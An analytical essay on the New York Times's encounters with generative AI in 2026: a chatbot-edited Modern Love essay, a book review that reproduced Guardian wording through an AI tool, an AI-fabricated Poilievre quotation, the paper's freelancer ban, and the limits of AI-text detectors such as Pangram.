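By 2025 the Times had the principles that InPublishing reprinted, in which it promised to be open about any "substantial use" of generative AI. It is unclear whether using several chatbots as a first reader counts as substantial. The word suggests more than a question about tone, but Gilgan consulted the chatbots repeatedly and at every level, from the story arc to the paragraph.

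### Is a chatbot just another editor?

Gilgan argues that AI generated content for her essay "no more so than an editor would". According to Landymore, she told The Atlantic that she had used it as a "collaborative editor". Her argument deserves to be taken seriously, because writers have always had help, often a great deal of it, and are still considered the authors. A letter in Scientific American's *Readers respond to the March 2026 issue* gives the example of Maxwell Perkins, who drastically reshaped Thomas Wolfe's books and whom everyone still regards as Wolfe's editor. If the help is the same, it is odd for authorship to depend on who or what provided it.

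Several people in journalism accept some version of this. Megan McArdle, a columnist at The Washington Post, advises writers to think of a chatbot as partly "a first-pass editor", as Africa Is a Country reports with some distaste. In a statement quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Paul Gigot, the editorial page editor of The Wall Street Journal, said that people will use AI for research, grammar and editing, and that what matters to the paper is whether a piece contains the author's original argument. TechSpot noted in 2025 that the Times itself lets staff journalists use AI to suggest edits. Access also matters, because a good freelance editor costs money. 404 Media quotes a post by Mack Collier, who writes a small newsletter, admitting that without AI it would be more obvious that the newsletter's posts "needed a good editor".

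One objection to the comparison is that a chatbot can rewrite everything. When Dupré told Gilgan that no earlier writing tool could generate or transform a whole text, Gilgan agreed about the danger and said that AI could do it all for her if she wanted to be lazy. The objection is weakened by the fact that humans can rewrite everything too, and ghostwriters do so for a living. But a person needs hours to redraft a 1,500-word essay and usually wants something in return, so few unpublished writers ever get that much help. A chatbot does it in seconds, as often as the writer likes. That is a decent reason for a newspaper to ban even uses of AI that fall well short of rewriting, since an editor who receives an essay can't see how much a chatbot changed, but it doesn't show how much one changed Gilgan's.

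Defector also objects to comparing a chatbot to a human editor. It argues that a human editor changes a piece according to their own ideas about what would improve it, while a chatbot follows patterns in other people's writing. Gilgan had also directed the chatbot toward the tastes of one editor, Dan Jones. In Defector's view, the chatbot's changes therefore removed whatever was distinctive about her, as if she had asked for her story as Jones would have written it.

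Part of this argument would also apply to human editors, who learned their trade from other people's writing, and to freelancers, who study a column before they pitch to it, as any writing teacher would tell them to. Defector also reports that Gilgan had the chatbots digest earlier Modern Love columns and detect the patterns in them. In her interview with Dupré, Gilgan spoke of general information about getting published there.

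The remaining worry is scale. Jones's habits, if Bauer is right about them, affect one column, while the tendencies of ChatGPT and a few competitors affect the work of many millions of people. Each writer may get a slightly better essay while essays in general become more alike. This distinguishes a chatbot from Maxwell Perkins, and it matters most when the software supplies words. It matters less for a question about whether a mother is being fair to her ex-husband, although advice can also be generic, as "focus on a tight story arc" is.

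Livingstone thinks that generic advice does particular harm in a memoir. She once began an essay about an abortion she had as a teenager, expecting to say simply that she had no regrets. Months of drafting showed her that her feelings were much more mixed, and she believes that AI would have helped her polish the simple version. Literary Hub's *Why can’t human editors identify AI?* similarly argues that drafting and rewriting are themselves thinking, so a writer who hands over any stage of them hands over some of the thought. This argument is persuasive about how good essays get written but less useful as a test of authorship, because an impatient human editor who demands a clean arc in 1,500 words does the same damage. Livingstone concedes that the column's length was part of the problem. She is also guessing about Gilgan, who had by then been trying to tell this story for some 15 years.

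Another reply is that readers didn't know about the chatbots. Readers aren't told about human editing either, but they expect it. In 2025 few would have assumed that a mother's account of her son rejecting her had been through ChatGPT several times, and many would have wanted to know, because people read the column for a stranger's own voice. This reply seems the most convincing, and it applies to everything Gilgan did with her drafts, including the questions about tone. But it supports a label more than a ban, since one line under the essay would have told readers about the chatbots. The Times could have printed that line only if it knew about them, and no published account reports whether Gilgan told her editors or whether they asked.

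## The book review that repeated The Guardian

On 6 January 2026, The Times published Alex Preston's review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by the French writer Jean-Baptiste Andrea. A reader found that part of it closely followed a review that the critic Christobel Kent had written for The Guardian the previous August. Nobody has traced a sentence of Gilgan's essay to another writer in this way.

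Preston was no beginner. He had six books to his name and had written for the Financial Times, The Economist and The Guardian itself.

### The tip and the editors' note

The reader wrote to the Times in late March. The paper questioned Preston, who admitted that he had used an AI tool and failed to catch the Guardian material. On Monday 30 March, editors added a note to the review with a link to Kent's. They also told The Guardian about the overlap and stopped working with Preston, who had written six reviews for the paper since 2021. Somers (2026), in *New York Times Book Review Cuts Ties With Freelancer Who Used AI*, reported the split the same day, so Dupré's April date is slightly off. Preston told the paper that he had not used AI on his other reviews, and the editors wrote that they had found no problems in them.

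The Guardian ran its own report with an apology from Preston, which Schaub quotes at length in *NYT Drops Book Reviewer Who Admits to AI Use*. Preston said he was "hugely embarrassed" and apologised to Kent and both newspapers.

Landymore, in *NYT Cuts Ties With Writer as Scrutiny of AI Content Grows*, printed the clearest match, a long sentence about the novel's minor characters:

| Kent, August 2025 | Preston, January 2026 |
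|---|---|
| "rich in smaller characters, from the lazy Machiavellian Stefano" | "rich in secondary characters, from the lazy, Machiavellian Stefano" |
| "prone to speaking in tongues and dressing up in ragtag begged-and-borrowed uniforms" | "who speaks in tongues and dresses in scavenged uniforms" |

Two critics of the same novel will mention some of the same characters, but they will hardly ever pick the same details in the same order and also both use "lazy", "Machiavellian" and "otherworldly" (the word both reviews use for the twin in the uniforms). The second review rewords nearly every phrase, and the two have no identical stretch of 30 characters. A student hiding a borrowed sentence would reword it in much the same way, but a language model does this without intending to hide anything.

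It is less clear how much of the review came from Kent. The editors wrote of similar "language and details", while *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* (Kavanagh, 2026) describes phrases and full paragraphs.

### How Kent's sentences could get into the draft

Neither Preston nor the Times named the tool in their public statements. An article in UnHerd calls it ChatGPT but gives no source.

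According to The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied*, the tool went online and took the passages from Kent's review. The site inferred this from how similar the sentences are, and it is probably right, because the model is unlikely to have memorized a single article only a few months old during training. For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots of that year ordinary writing tasks and searched a huge collection of web pages for matching text. Short matches were common, many of them stock phrases, but only about 2.5% of the chatbots' texts contained an exact match of 100 characters.

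Preston's instructions made copying more likely. He gave his fullest account in an email to Sam Leith, the literary editor of The Spectator, who published it with permission in *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*. Preston wrote that he had drafted the review himself, but that it was too short and he was "rushing badly and drowning slightly". He asked an AI tool to "expand and smooth" it and to apply American spelling and the Times's house style.

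A tool can smooth a review using only the draft, but to expand one it needs more material about the book. A commenter on Leith's post pointed out that a chatbot cannot read a new novel and form an opinion of it, so it can draw only on what other critics have said. Kent's sentence, with its list of named characters, was the sort of material that a short review lacks.

Leith suspects that her lines came through nearly intact because there were few other reviews to blend them with. He finds some comfort in this, since most critics file a few weeks before publication, when there is little or nothing to copy. But British critics had a head start of about five months on this novel. Wills's review for the Historical Novel Society, *Watching Over Her*, dates the English translation to August 2025, and Simon & Schuster's page, *Watching Over Her*, dates the American edition to 6 January 2026. British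 critics will also have a head start on many other foreign novels that American papers review, so Leith's reassurance does not apply to those books.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that makes it easier to believe a professional writer could overlook another critic's sentence in a review of about 1,000 words. Three language models revised 86 pre-ChatGPT student essays on self-driving cars under various instructions. The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students had when revising their own drafts. Requests to complete or expand an essay changed its meaning most, but even a request to fix only the grammar could change it. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and a grammar edit reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

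Few sentences in a text like that are exactly as the writer left them, so the writer may mistake an unfamiliar one for a reworded version of something in the draft, especially when in a hurry. This makes Preston's oversight plausible, but it hardly excuses sending the result to an editor without comparing it with the original.

### Drafting or editing

The published accounts seem to disagree about what Preston did. TheWrap, which broke the story, reported that he had admitted to the Times that he used AI "to help draft the piece". Preston told the site in an email that he had used an "A.I. editing tool improperly on a draft I had written".

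The phrase "help draft" is TheWrap's paraphrase. The Times's spokesperson said only that the tool had assisted Preston "in producing the piece", and the editors' note described Guardian material entering "his draft". Neither statement contradicts his claim to have written a draft first.

But "editing" understates what Preston asked the tool to do. He asked it for another 150 words, which an editor would normally ask the writer to supply. At least some of the sentences were therefore new, even if the review was his "in the vast majority of its substance", as he told Leith.

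Leith believes Preston, whom he has known for years and whose reviews he has published, though he wonders in a footnote whether this makes him too lenient. He briefly considered that Preston might have copied Kent by hand and blamed the software, but decided that no sane person would plagiarise The Guardian in The New York Times and expect nobody to notice.

A columnist for UnHerd is harder on Preston. The columnist argues that no writer is too rushed to read a text before sending it off, so Preston probably read the whole review and knew that some sentences were not his, but did not know that they were Kent's. This is persuasive, because someone who asks for a longer review and gets one must realise that the tool has added something. It also fits most of what Preston has said, since he denies recognising Kent's language but does not deny asking for additions. His original draft would show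 how much the tool added, but he has not published it.

The difference affects how much blame he deserves. A critic who has a chatbot write a review from scratch is passing off opinions he may never have formed, about a book he may not have read. If he instead forms his own view and then lets software pad the text, he has deceived readers about a few sentences and been careless with the rest, and an editor might give him another chance.

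Both would breach the rules in the May 2026 email. The ban covers editing as well as drafting, so Preston's defence would itself admit a breach, and even asking only for American spelling would have broken the input rule.

This is severe, but a milder rule would be hard to enforce. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examines academic conferences that let reviewers polish their reports with AI but not generate them. The AI detector Pangram did not wrongly flag human reviews that had Grammarly-style edits. But when a language model had translated a review or polished it to match the reviewer's style, Pangram wrongly flagged too many for a conference to rely on it. A Times editor who allowed polishing would likewise have to take the writer's word that the AI had done nothing more.

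### Which fault the Times punished

Preston used AI on a review without telling his editors, and he published another critic's work without credit. These faults can easily occur separately, but the Times condemned them together. In the note, the editors wrote that "his reliance on AI and his use of unattributed work by another writer" clearly violated the paper's standards. They did not say whether he would have lost his work for either fault alone.

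A critic who had copied Kent's sentence by hand would almost certainly have lost future work from the Times too. The outcome is much less certain for a critic whose chatbot had added three harmless sentences that nobody could trace. Gilgan is the nearest real example, and no published report mentions a penalty for her, which suggests that the copying was decisive for Preston. The comparison is imperfect, because Gilgan denied that AI had generated her text and the Times has little future work to withhold from someone who has sold it one personal essay. TheWrap reported that the Times Guild cited the review in a letter to management, where it treated Preston's case as one about AI.

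The copying is still plagiarism even though software did it. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own, and Preston's review did that under his byline. His ignorance is a reason for a lighter penalty, but Kent lost the credit for her sentence whether or not he knew. He is still to blame, since he chose to use the tool and was the only person in a position to check what it had added.

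The UnHerd columnist goes further, arguing that taking the words of "no one in particular" is just as bad as plagiarism. On this view, Preston's real mistake may have been to expect the machine to blend hundreds of sources until nobody could recognise any of them. The columnist is right about the reader, who wanted Preston's prose and would have been misled either way. But blended text would not have wronged a particular critic. Undisclosed AI use wronged the Times and its readers, and the copying also wronged Kent, who had done the work and was owed an apology. An outsider comparing the two newspapers could detect the copying but not the AI use.

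### Criticism as a personal response

Kavanagh, who teaches at the University of Melbourne and reviews books for The Guardian, noticed that Preston's apology dealt mostly with the overlap, implying that the review would have been fine without Kent's language. Kavanagh objects to using AI for criticism at all. Someone else can supply information about a novel, but a review is supposed to report one person's experience of reading it. A critic who hands over the assessment betrays the trust of the novelist, who assumes that the critic has read the book and thought about it, and of the reader, who assumes that the verdict is the critic's own.

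If Preston's account is true, he had read the novel and reached his own verdict, so the argument applies to him only in part. But the borrowed sentence included Kent's impressions of the characters as well as plot, and readers of the Times took her words "lazy", "Machiavellian" and "otherworldly" for Preston's.

Neal gives the best reply in *The 800-Word Book Review*, doubting that short newspaper reviews contain much personal response. In 800 to 1,000 words, a critic has to summarise the plot, introduce the author, describe the style and give a verdict, which leaves hardly any room to say what reading the book was like. The result can be hard to tell from marketing copy. Neal includes Kent's review in this complaint and quotes its description of Italy as "a country of contradictions, battered, war-torn, divided, misguided and miraculous". Simon & Schuster now uses that sentence to advertise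 the novel.

Neal does not want AI to take over the job, however. He thinks critics should put more of themselves into their reviews, as the novelist Karl Ove Knausgaard did when he reviewed Michel Houellebecq's *Submission* for the Times in 2015. Knausgaard had never read Joris-Karl Huysmans, the French writer whom Houellebecq's book discusses, and instead of looking him up, he took one of Huysmans's novels to his daughter's gymnastics practice. As Neal admits, that review ran to 4,500 words, and few newspaper critics get that many.

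Neal's reply works well for the plot summary, which is much the same whoever writes it, but less well for the verdict. Even from a formulaic review, people learn whether someone who has read the book thinks it is worth their time, and there is some evidence that AI changes such judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Among those who let a chatbot write much of the essay, the share who took no side was 69% higher than among those who had no chatbot. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied as the others were with theirs. The researchers then compared reviews of the same scientific papers at a 2026 machine-learning conference, and found that scores were a point higher on average in reviews that a detector had classed as AI-written.

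Neither group was reviewing novels, and the essay writers used a small model that is now old. But a critic who drifts towards neutral or generous verdicts is of little use to anyone choosing a book. In the essay experiment, people who used the chatbot only to look things up or get advice wrote much like those who had no chatbot. A critic could probably ask a chatbot about Italian history and still write an honest review.

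## The false quotation in a staff reporter's article

In April 2026, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the Times's Canada bureau chief, published a fabricated quotation that an AI tool had given her. She is a senior staff journalist, unlike Kate Gilgan and Alex Preston, who were outside contributors.

Her article, *Carney seals a majority and remakes Canada’s Liberal Party* (2026), went online on 14 April, the day after Prime Minister Mark Carney's Liberals won three special elections and secured a majority in the House of Commons. In the previous months, Carney had also persuaded five opposition members, four of them Conservatives, to "cross the floor", or switch parties while keeping their seats. Stevis-Gridneff mentioned complaints that the defections betrayed voters, and Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, was the obvious person to quote on this.

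The original version of the article quoted Poilievre as calling the defectors "turncoats" in a March speech and telling any with a "shred of integrity left" to "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) prints this quotation next to its replacement, which comes from an April speech. In that speech, Poilievre said that in his personal opinion, when a member of Parliament switches parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out".

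Poilievre is hostile to the defectors in both versions, but in the false one he tells them to resign at once, while in the real one he proposes a new power for voters. Barrie 360, a local news site in Ontario, reported that he would not promise to try to ban floor crossing, and that in 2012 he had helped vote down a bill that would have banned it. The fabricated quotation therefore made him sound firmer on the issue than he was.

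### A question on Bluesky

A reader named Iris was the first person known to have doubted the quotation. Cyca (2026) reports in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, an article for the Canadian magazine The Walrus, that Iris replied to Stevis-Gridneff's Bluesky post about the Times article on 15 April and asked where the words came from. Iris had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't "find him saying this".

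The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after that reply. By then the quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy. A spokesperson told Cyca that the correction took so long because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. This is plausible, since many journalists post links there and never read the replies. But it suggests that the paper was relying on a reader to find the mistake, and that its own procedures did not catch it in those two weeks.

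The coverage differs slightly on dates. Dupré quotes a version of the correction that dates the article to 15 April, which was probably the day it appeared in print. Dupré also places the correction in the week before the May 2026 email, perhaps because that was when most people noticed it. Cyca, Tobitt and The Catch's *NYT's Canada Bureau Chief Used AI for Fake Poilievre Quote* all date the correction to 1 May, eleven days before the email.

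### From the speech to the page

The Times's spokesperson told Cyca that Stevis-Gridneff had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool gave her links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like transcribed quotations from it. One of these, the spokesperson said, was a summary that the software had written, and she put it in the article.

The trouble may have begun with the search itself. Poilievre had spoken to reporters in Richmond, British Columbia, on 9 April, the day after the Conservative member Marilyn Gladu joined the Liberals, as CTV News' *Poilievre deflects question on leadership after another Conservative MP defects to Liberals* reports. A speech from March was therefore not his latest statement on the subject. Either the tool found an old speech or somebody got the date wrong. Looking at the date on the video and running an ordinary news search for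 Gladu's name would have exposed the problem. The search would probably also have turned up the petition idea, which Barrie 360 had reported before the special elections. (The real quotation may come from the Richmond appearance, where Poilievre also complained of "dirty backroom deals", but the Times has only said that he gave the speech in April.)

The software then summarised the speech, or something written about it. A language model writes a summary by choosing likely words, and "turncoats" is a likely word in a passage about politicians who change parties. The spokesperson's account does not make clear whether the tool had a transcript of the video or only the text on the surrounding web page. Such a tool can produce a summary even without a source. At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, according to Tobitt, an AI tool that was supposed to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article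 made up results when the article was missing from its input.

At this stage, a reporter can check the quotation by getting the speaker's words from somewhere other than the AI tool. Many online videos have automatic captions, and searching those for "turncoats" takes less than a minute. Captions contain mistakes too, so the reporter still has to listen to the sentence. Cyca does something similar with her own interviews, using transcription software to find the passage she wants and then transcribing it by hand.

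Up to this point Stevis-Gridneff had an inaccurate summary, which is common in reporters' notes. If she had paraphrased it, the article would have misstated Poilievre's position, but by putting it in quotation marks she also presented it as his own words. *Handle Quotations with Care*, a standards memo from the American public broadcaster PBS, cites the Supreme Court's observation in the Masson case that quotation marks "indicate that the author is not involved in an interpretation".

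PBS wrote the memo for producers who shorten real interviews. Under it, they may condense, but they should not break apart the subject, verb and object of a sentence or swap in pieces from elsewhere. Ordinary trimming could not have turned Poilievre's real sentence, in which constituents petition, into the false one, in which members of Parliament resign.

The Times's editors wrote that AI had "rendered" the summary as a quotation, and the spokesperson said much the same about a transcript. That is probably accurate, but a chatbot generates quotation marks just as it generates the rest of its text, so they are no evidence that anyone said the words. A reporter should treat a chatbot's quotation as a paraphrase until they have confirmed it against the recording.

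Long experience in journalism evidently doesn't make false AI-generated quotations easy to spot, as Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland, learned in March 2026. He had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini to summarise reports for his blog and worked from the summaries. A journalist at NRC, the Dutch paper he once edited, found quotations that could not be verified in 15 of 53 posts. Vandermeersch admitted that he had put words into people's mouths and should have presented them as paraphrases.

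Editing was the last chance to catch the error before publication. Most newspapers do not have the fact-checking departments that magazines do. Slate explained in 2003, during the scandal over the Times reporter Jayson Blair, that the Times, like virtually every other daily, left nearly all checking to its writers. Even magazine checkers did not usually verify quotations word for word. That account is old, and the Times's 2024 AI principles require editors to review the results of any newsroom use of AI. But editors cannot take special care with a machine-made sentence if they don't know it is machine-made, and an angry remark by an opposition leader about defectors looks normal.

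An editor could have asked for the source of every quotation the reporter had not heard in person. The Times already asks outside opinion writers for annotated copies of their essays. But here an annotation alone might have made things worse, because the tool had supplied a link to an apparently relevant video, which would have looked like good sourcing until someone played it.

Since February, the Times had been training some of its staff to check the output of its in-house Epstein search system against the original documents. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that reporters were also taught to distrust the system's statistics and always add reporting of their own. The Times's fullest warning was therefore in place two months before the Carney article, but it was for a different tool. It is not publicly known whether Stevis-Gridneff had received that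 training.

Nguyen and colleagues think that citations help reporters trust a system because reporters can inspect the evidence. The Poilievre quotation shows the danger in this, since a busy reporter may see a citation and feel no need to check it.

### What the editors disclosed

In a note at the bottom of the article, the editors describe the remark as an "A.I.-generated summary of his views about Canadian politics" and say that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy" of the tool's answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied much of the note to his blog, including a further sentence in which the editors say that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats "in that speech", meaning the one in April. They do not explain what had happened to the speech in March.

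This is fairly candid for a newspaper correction, since the editors could have written that the article had misquoted Poilievre and left AI out of it. But they did not name the tool, and the spokesperson declined to name it when Cyca asked. Semafor had reported in 2025 that the Times approved particular AI products for staff and excluded ChatGPT, so without the tool's name, nobody outside the paper can tell whether the reporter used unapproved software or whether an approved product produced the false quotation.

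The note also gives no indication that an editor checked the quotation or had any duty to, and mentions only the reporter's failure. The Times did not disclose whether Stevis-Gridneff faced any consequences, and she told Cyca that she was not at liberty to discuss the incident. The editors wrote in their note on Preston's review that they had found no problems in his earlier pieces for the paper. The copies of the Carney note that Tobitt and Willison published contain no such assurance about Stevis-Gridneff's other articles.

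The editors also described her conduct more gently, as a missed check, whereas they called Preston's a clear violation of the paper's standards. Using AI to locate a video would be ordinary research, but printing its answer unchecked is hard to reconcile with the principles that InPublishing reprinted, which require beginning with vetted facts. Cyca asked whether staff may put AI-generated text in articles if they check it for errors, and the spokesperson would not answer that either.

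### The criticism

Cyca thinks the Times treated a serious offence as a minor mistake. She argues that copying a quotation out of a generative AI program is "a different category of error" from the mishearings and typos reporters have always made. She compares it with the inventions of Jayson Blair, who left the Times in 2003, and fears that fabrication no longer ends careers, "at least, not for everyone".

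The comparison with Blair is fair from the readers' point of view, since both reporters' articles contained made-up words or details. It is less fair to Stevis-Gridneff, because Blair knew he was inventing things and nothing published suggests that she knew the quotation was false. Recklessness is a better charge than fraud, although an editor might reasonably decide that recklessness with a quotation from a party leader also deserves a penalty.

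Cyca is more persuasive about the errors nobody finds. Poilievre is one of the most closely watched politicians in Canada and speaks in public, so a stranger could check this quotation. Few readers could check a remark by a shop owner or a minor official. Cyca also wonders about people who notice that the Times has misquoted them but don't want to challenge such a powerful newspaper. One discovered case cannot show how common the problem is, but the undiscovered ones would mostly involve people like these.

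She also argues that a bureau chief's own conduct is "arguably, the actual policy in effect" because it sets the standard for the journalists below her. This goes further than the evidence, since there is no public information about how anyone else in the bureau uses AI, but it does explain why the author's rank made the episode more embarrassing.

CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) called the correction "humiliating". It also describes a mistake at the Sacramento Bee that casts doubt on the Times's remedy, which was for the reporter to check. The Bee used an AI tool to make a new version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against the congressman Eric Swalwell, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The journalists who had written the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. An executive at McClatchy, which owns the Bee, said the sentence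 was unclear about which witness it referred to. People who read a fluent text for errors can overlook a false sentence even when they know the material well. Comparing each quotation with a recording is slower, but it can catch a false quotation that looks right.

### An email to the wrong people

On 12 May the Times wrote to its freelancers. CJR found the timing "a bit strange", since a bureau chief had written the Carney article. It reports that a spokesperson denied any connection with recent events, but the statement it quotes contains no denial and is the same general one about regular guidance that Dupré received. Pugliese, who had already written about the quotation, complained that there had been no public update on it and ended her post with a section headed "Just freelancers?" The spokesperson's account of how the reporter had used AI appeared in The Walrus that same day.

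Stevis-Gridneff was on staff, so the freelancer policy could not have prevented her error, and it might not have done so even if it had applied to her. The output rule forbids contributors to submit AI-generated text, which would have covered the false quotation. But she evidently took the quotation for a transcript, and a freelancer who made the same mistake would not have known to remove it. The input rule would not have helped either, because asking what Poilievre had said recently does not require pasting in notes or a draft. The most useful part of the policy would have been its inclusion of AI search products, if that had kept her from using the tool to look for the speech.

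A rule to prevent this error would forbid staff to publish any quotation from an AI tool until they had found it in the original recording or document. Ars Technica, which dismissed a reporter over a similar failure, later tightened its rules on quotations. The Times does not appear to have announced a comparable change for its staff. According to Abu-Fadel, staff receive training before they get access to News Agent. That training covers only one in-house program, and a reporter on deadline can use many others to look for a politician's latest remarks.

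## Whether AI detectors can enforce the ban

People outside the Times raised the first known doubts about Gilgan's essay, Preston's review and the Poilievre quotation. There is no public evidence that the Times uses an AI detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Dupré's account of the May 2026 email and the freelancer policy mentions no such software. Some publishers with a similar ban announce that they screen for AI text, and World History Encyclopedia's *Behind the Scenes* names the detector, Pangram.

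The Times may still scan submissions privately, but if it does, a high score doesn't always stop publication. On 25 November 2026 its opinion section ran an essay in which the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers put the essay through Pangram, which classed more than 70% of it as AI-generated, and Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result. Alpert denies using AI to write it. The Times did not respond to Dupré.

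### How a trained detector works

The simplest detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, based on the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. Chatbots pick likely words, so a very predictable passage looks machine-made. But some human writing is predictable too, especially famous documents that appear many times in a model's training data. This may be why a detector called ZeroGPT labeled the United States Constitution AI-written in 2023, an episode that The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* recalls. OpenAI withdrew its own detector the same year because of its low accuracy.

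Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram that year, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). Their program is a classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples. The developers pair texts written by people with chatbot versions. For example, they take a magazine's book review and have a chatbot review the same book in the same style. They show the network many such pairs and adjust its internal numbers until it can distinguish the human text from the chatbot's. Each pair shares a subject and a form, so the network has to rely on differences in the wording.

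Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, call the chatbot's version of a human text a "synthetic mirror". After a first round of training, they run the detector on a large body of human writing and collect the false positives, the human texts it wrongly flags as AI. They make mirrors of those texts, add the new pairs to the training data and train again. This focuses training on the human prose that is easiest to mistake for a chatbot's, which should reduce false positives.

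Pangram can highlight phrases typical of AI, but people write those phrases too. An editor who suspects plagiarism can compare Kent's review with Preston's, but a detector gives the editor no second document to check against.

### What the percentage means

Pangram divides a long text into windows and labels each one. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) scored each book by the share of its windows labeled anything other than "Human Written". An essay with eight windows, five of them flagged, would score 62.5%. The score estimates how much of the text shows signs of AI, not the probability that the writer used AI, although people often read it that way.

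In March 2026 Chakrabarty, a computer-science professor at Stony Brook University, ran Gilgan's Modern Love essay through the AI detector Pangram, which estimated that AI had generated more than 60% of it. Vara then tried four other detectors and reported in The Atlantic that two flagged 30% of the essay, one found no AI, and one indicated possible AI use but gave no figure.

Gilgan had used chatbots as editors, so the accuracy of these results is hard to judge. Pangram's figure may be reasonable if she adopted suggested wordings throughout, but if she took only advice on structure, the detector that found no AI may have been right about the sentences. Pangram does better than its rivals in most tests, which is a reason to give its figure more weight, but those tests mostly use texts written entirely by humans or entirely by machines.

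AI detectors' estimates of how much of a text is AI-written can be badly wrong. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* describes a test of Turnitin, a program that universities use. Its estimates were often too high for essays with 15% to 40% AI text and consistently too low for essays with 70% or more. The essayist deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reports that Pangram, another detector, classed a whole essay as human but a section of the same essay, submitted separately, as 100% AI.

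### Why edited text is harder to classify

A chatbot's stylistic patterns appear throughout an article it writes from scratch, but an article it only edits may keep most of the writer's vocabulary and sentence structure. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports this difference, though it also found some traces of editing. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. But an edited paragraph may contain neither word, and plenty of people use both.

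A single score also doesn't show what kind of editing took place. *MixDetect* (2026) defines the overall amount of AI editing as its scope (how much of the text the AI changed) multiplied by its intensity (how heavily the AI changed it). If AI almost completely rewrites a fifth of one essay, with a scope of 0.2 and an intensity of 0.9, the product is 0.18. If it lightly changes nearly all of another, with a scope of 0.9 and an intensity of 0.2, the product is also 0.18. An editor at the Times would probably worry more about the first essay, where a chatbot may have supplied the ending.

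Pangram classed an August 2026 Washington Post column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, as 100% AI-written. Schnell told Albergotti (*AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, 2026) that he had written it from his own thinking and then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. The score alone doesn't show whether he understated what ChatGPT did or whether a writer can do most of the thinking and writing and still get the highest possible score.

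The Times's ban forbids both AI editing and AI drafting, so enforcing it doesn't require telling them apart. But the ban covers even a single reworded sentence, which detectors are not built to catch. EditLens, a model for measuring AI editing, gives each text a score, and the version tested for the study of AI editors classifies anything below 0.16 as human. A text with a few commas corrected by AI would presumably score below 0.16, and the Times would miss the violation.

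An editor could try to catch more AI editing by acting on "mixed" verdicts, which detectors give to texts that seem partly human and partly AI, but this raises the risk of accusing an innocent writer. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on college applicants' essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely gave a human essay the full "AI" label. Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they also accepted its less confident verdicts. This should especially worry the editors of Modern Love, since a personal essay for the column probably has more in common with an admissions essay than with a news report.

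No detector can enforce the input rule, because pasting an essay into a chatbot leaves no trace in the text if the writer changes nothing.

### AI text in American newspapers

The largest study of the subject suggests that newspapers were already publishing a good deal of AI text before the Times sent its email. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, as well as 44,803 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from August 2022 to September 2025. The researchers ran everything through Pangram and counted both "AI-generated" and "mixed" articles as AI use.

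Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles in the summer sample, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. At the three national papers, Pangram flagged opinion pieces 6.4 times as often as news that summer:

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% | 1.6 |
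| The Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% | 10.1 |
| The Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% | 6.8 |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% | 6.4 |

The Times had the lowest rate for opinion and the highest for news, but the news figure is shaky. Given the combined rate of 0.71%, Times articles made up at most about an eighth of the news sample, so the figure probably rests on a couple of dozen flagged articles or fewer.

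Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists. Veteran columnists had flag rates below 0.5%, which gives some reason to pay special attention to outsiders. But 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces were classified as a mix of human and AI writing, and for those the researchers could not tell whether AI had drafted a passage or edited it.

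Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found only seven in which the author disclosed AI use. In a separate check of 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles, 41 of the AI-generated articles contained at least one false or unsupported claim, compared with five of the human-written ones. One article included quotations that the researchers couldn't find in the transcript of the meeting it described.

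The study has a conflict of interest. Emi and Spero co-wrote it, and their company, which sells AI detection software, benefits from a finding that newspapers contain a lot of undisclosed AI text.

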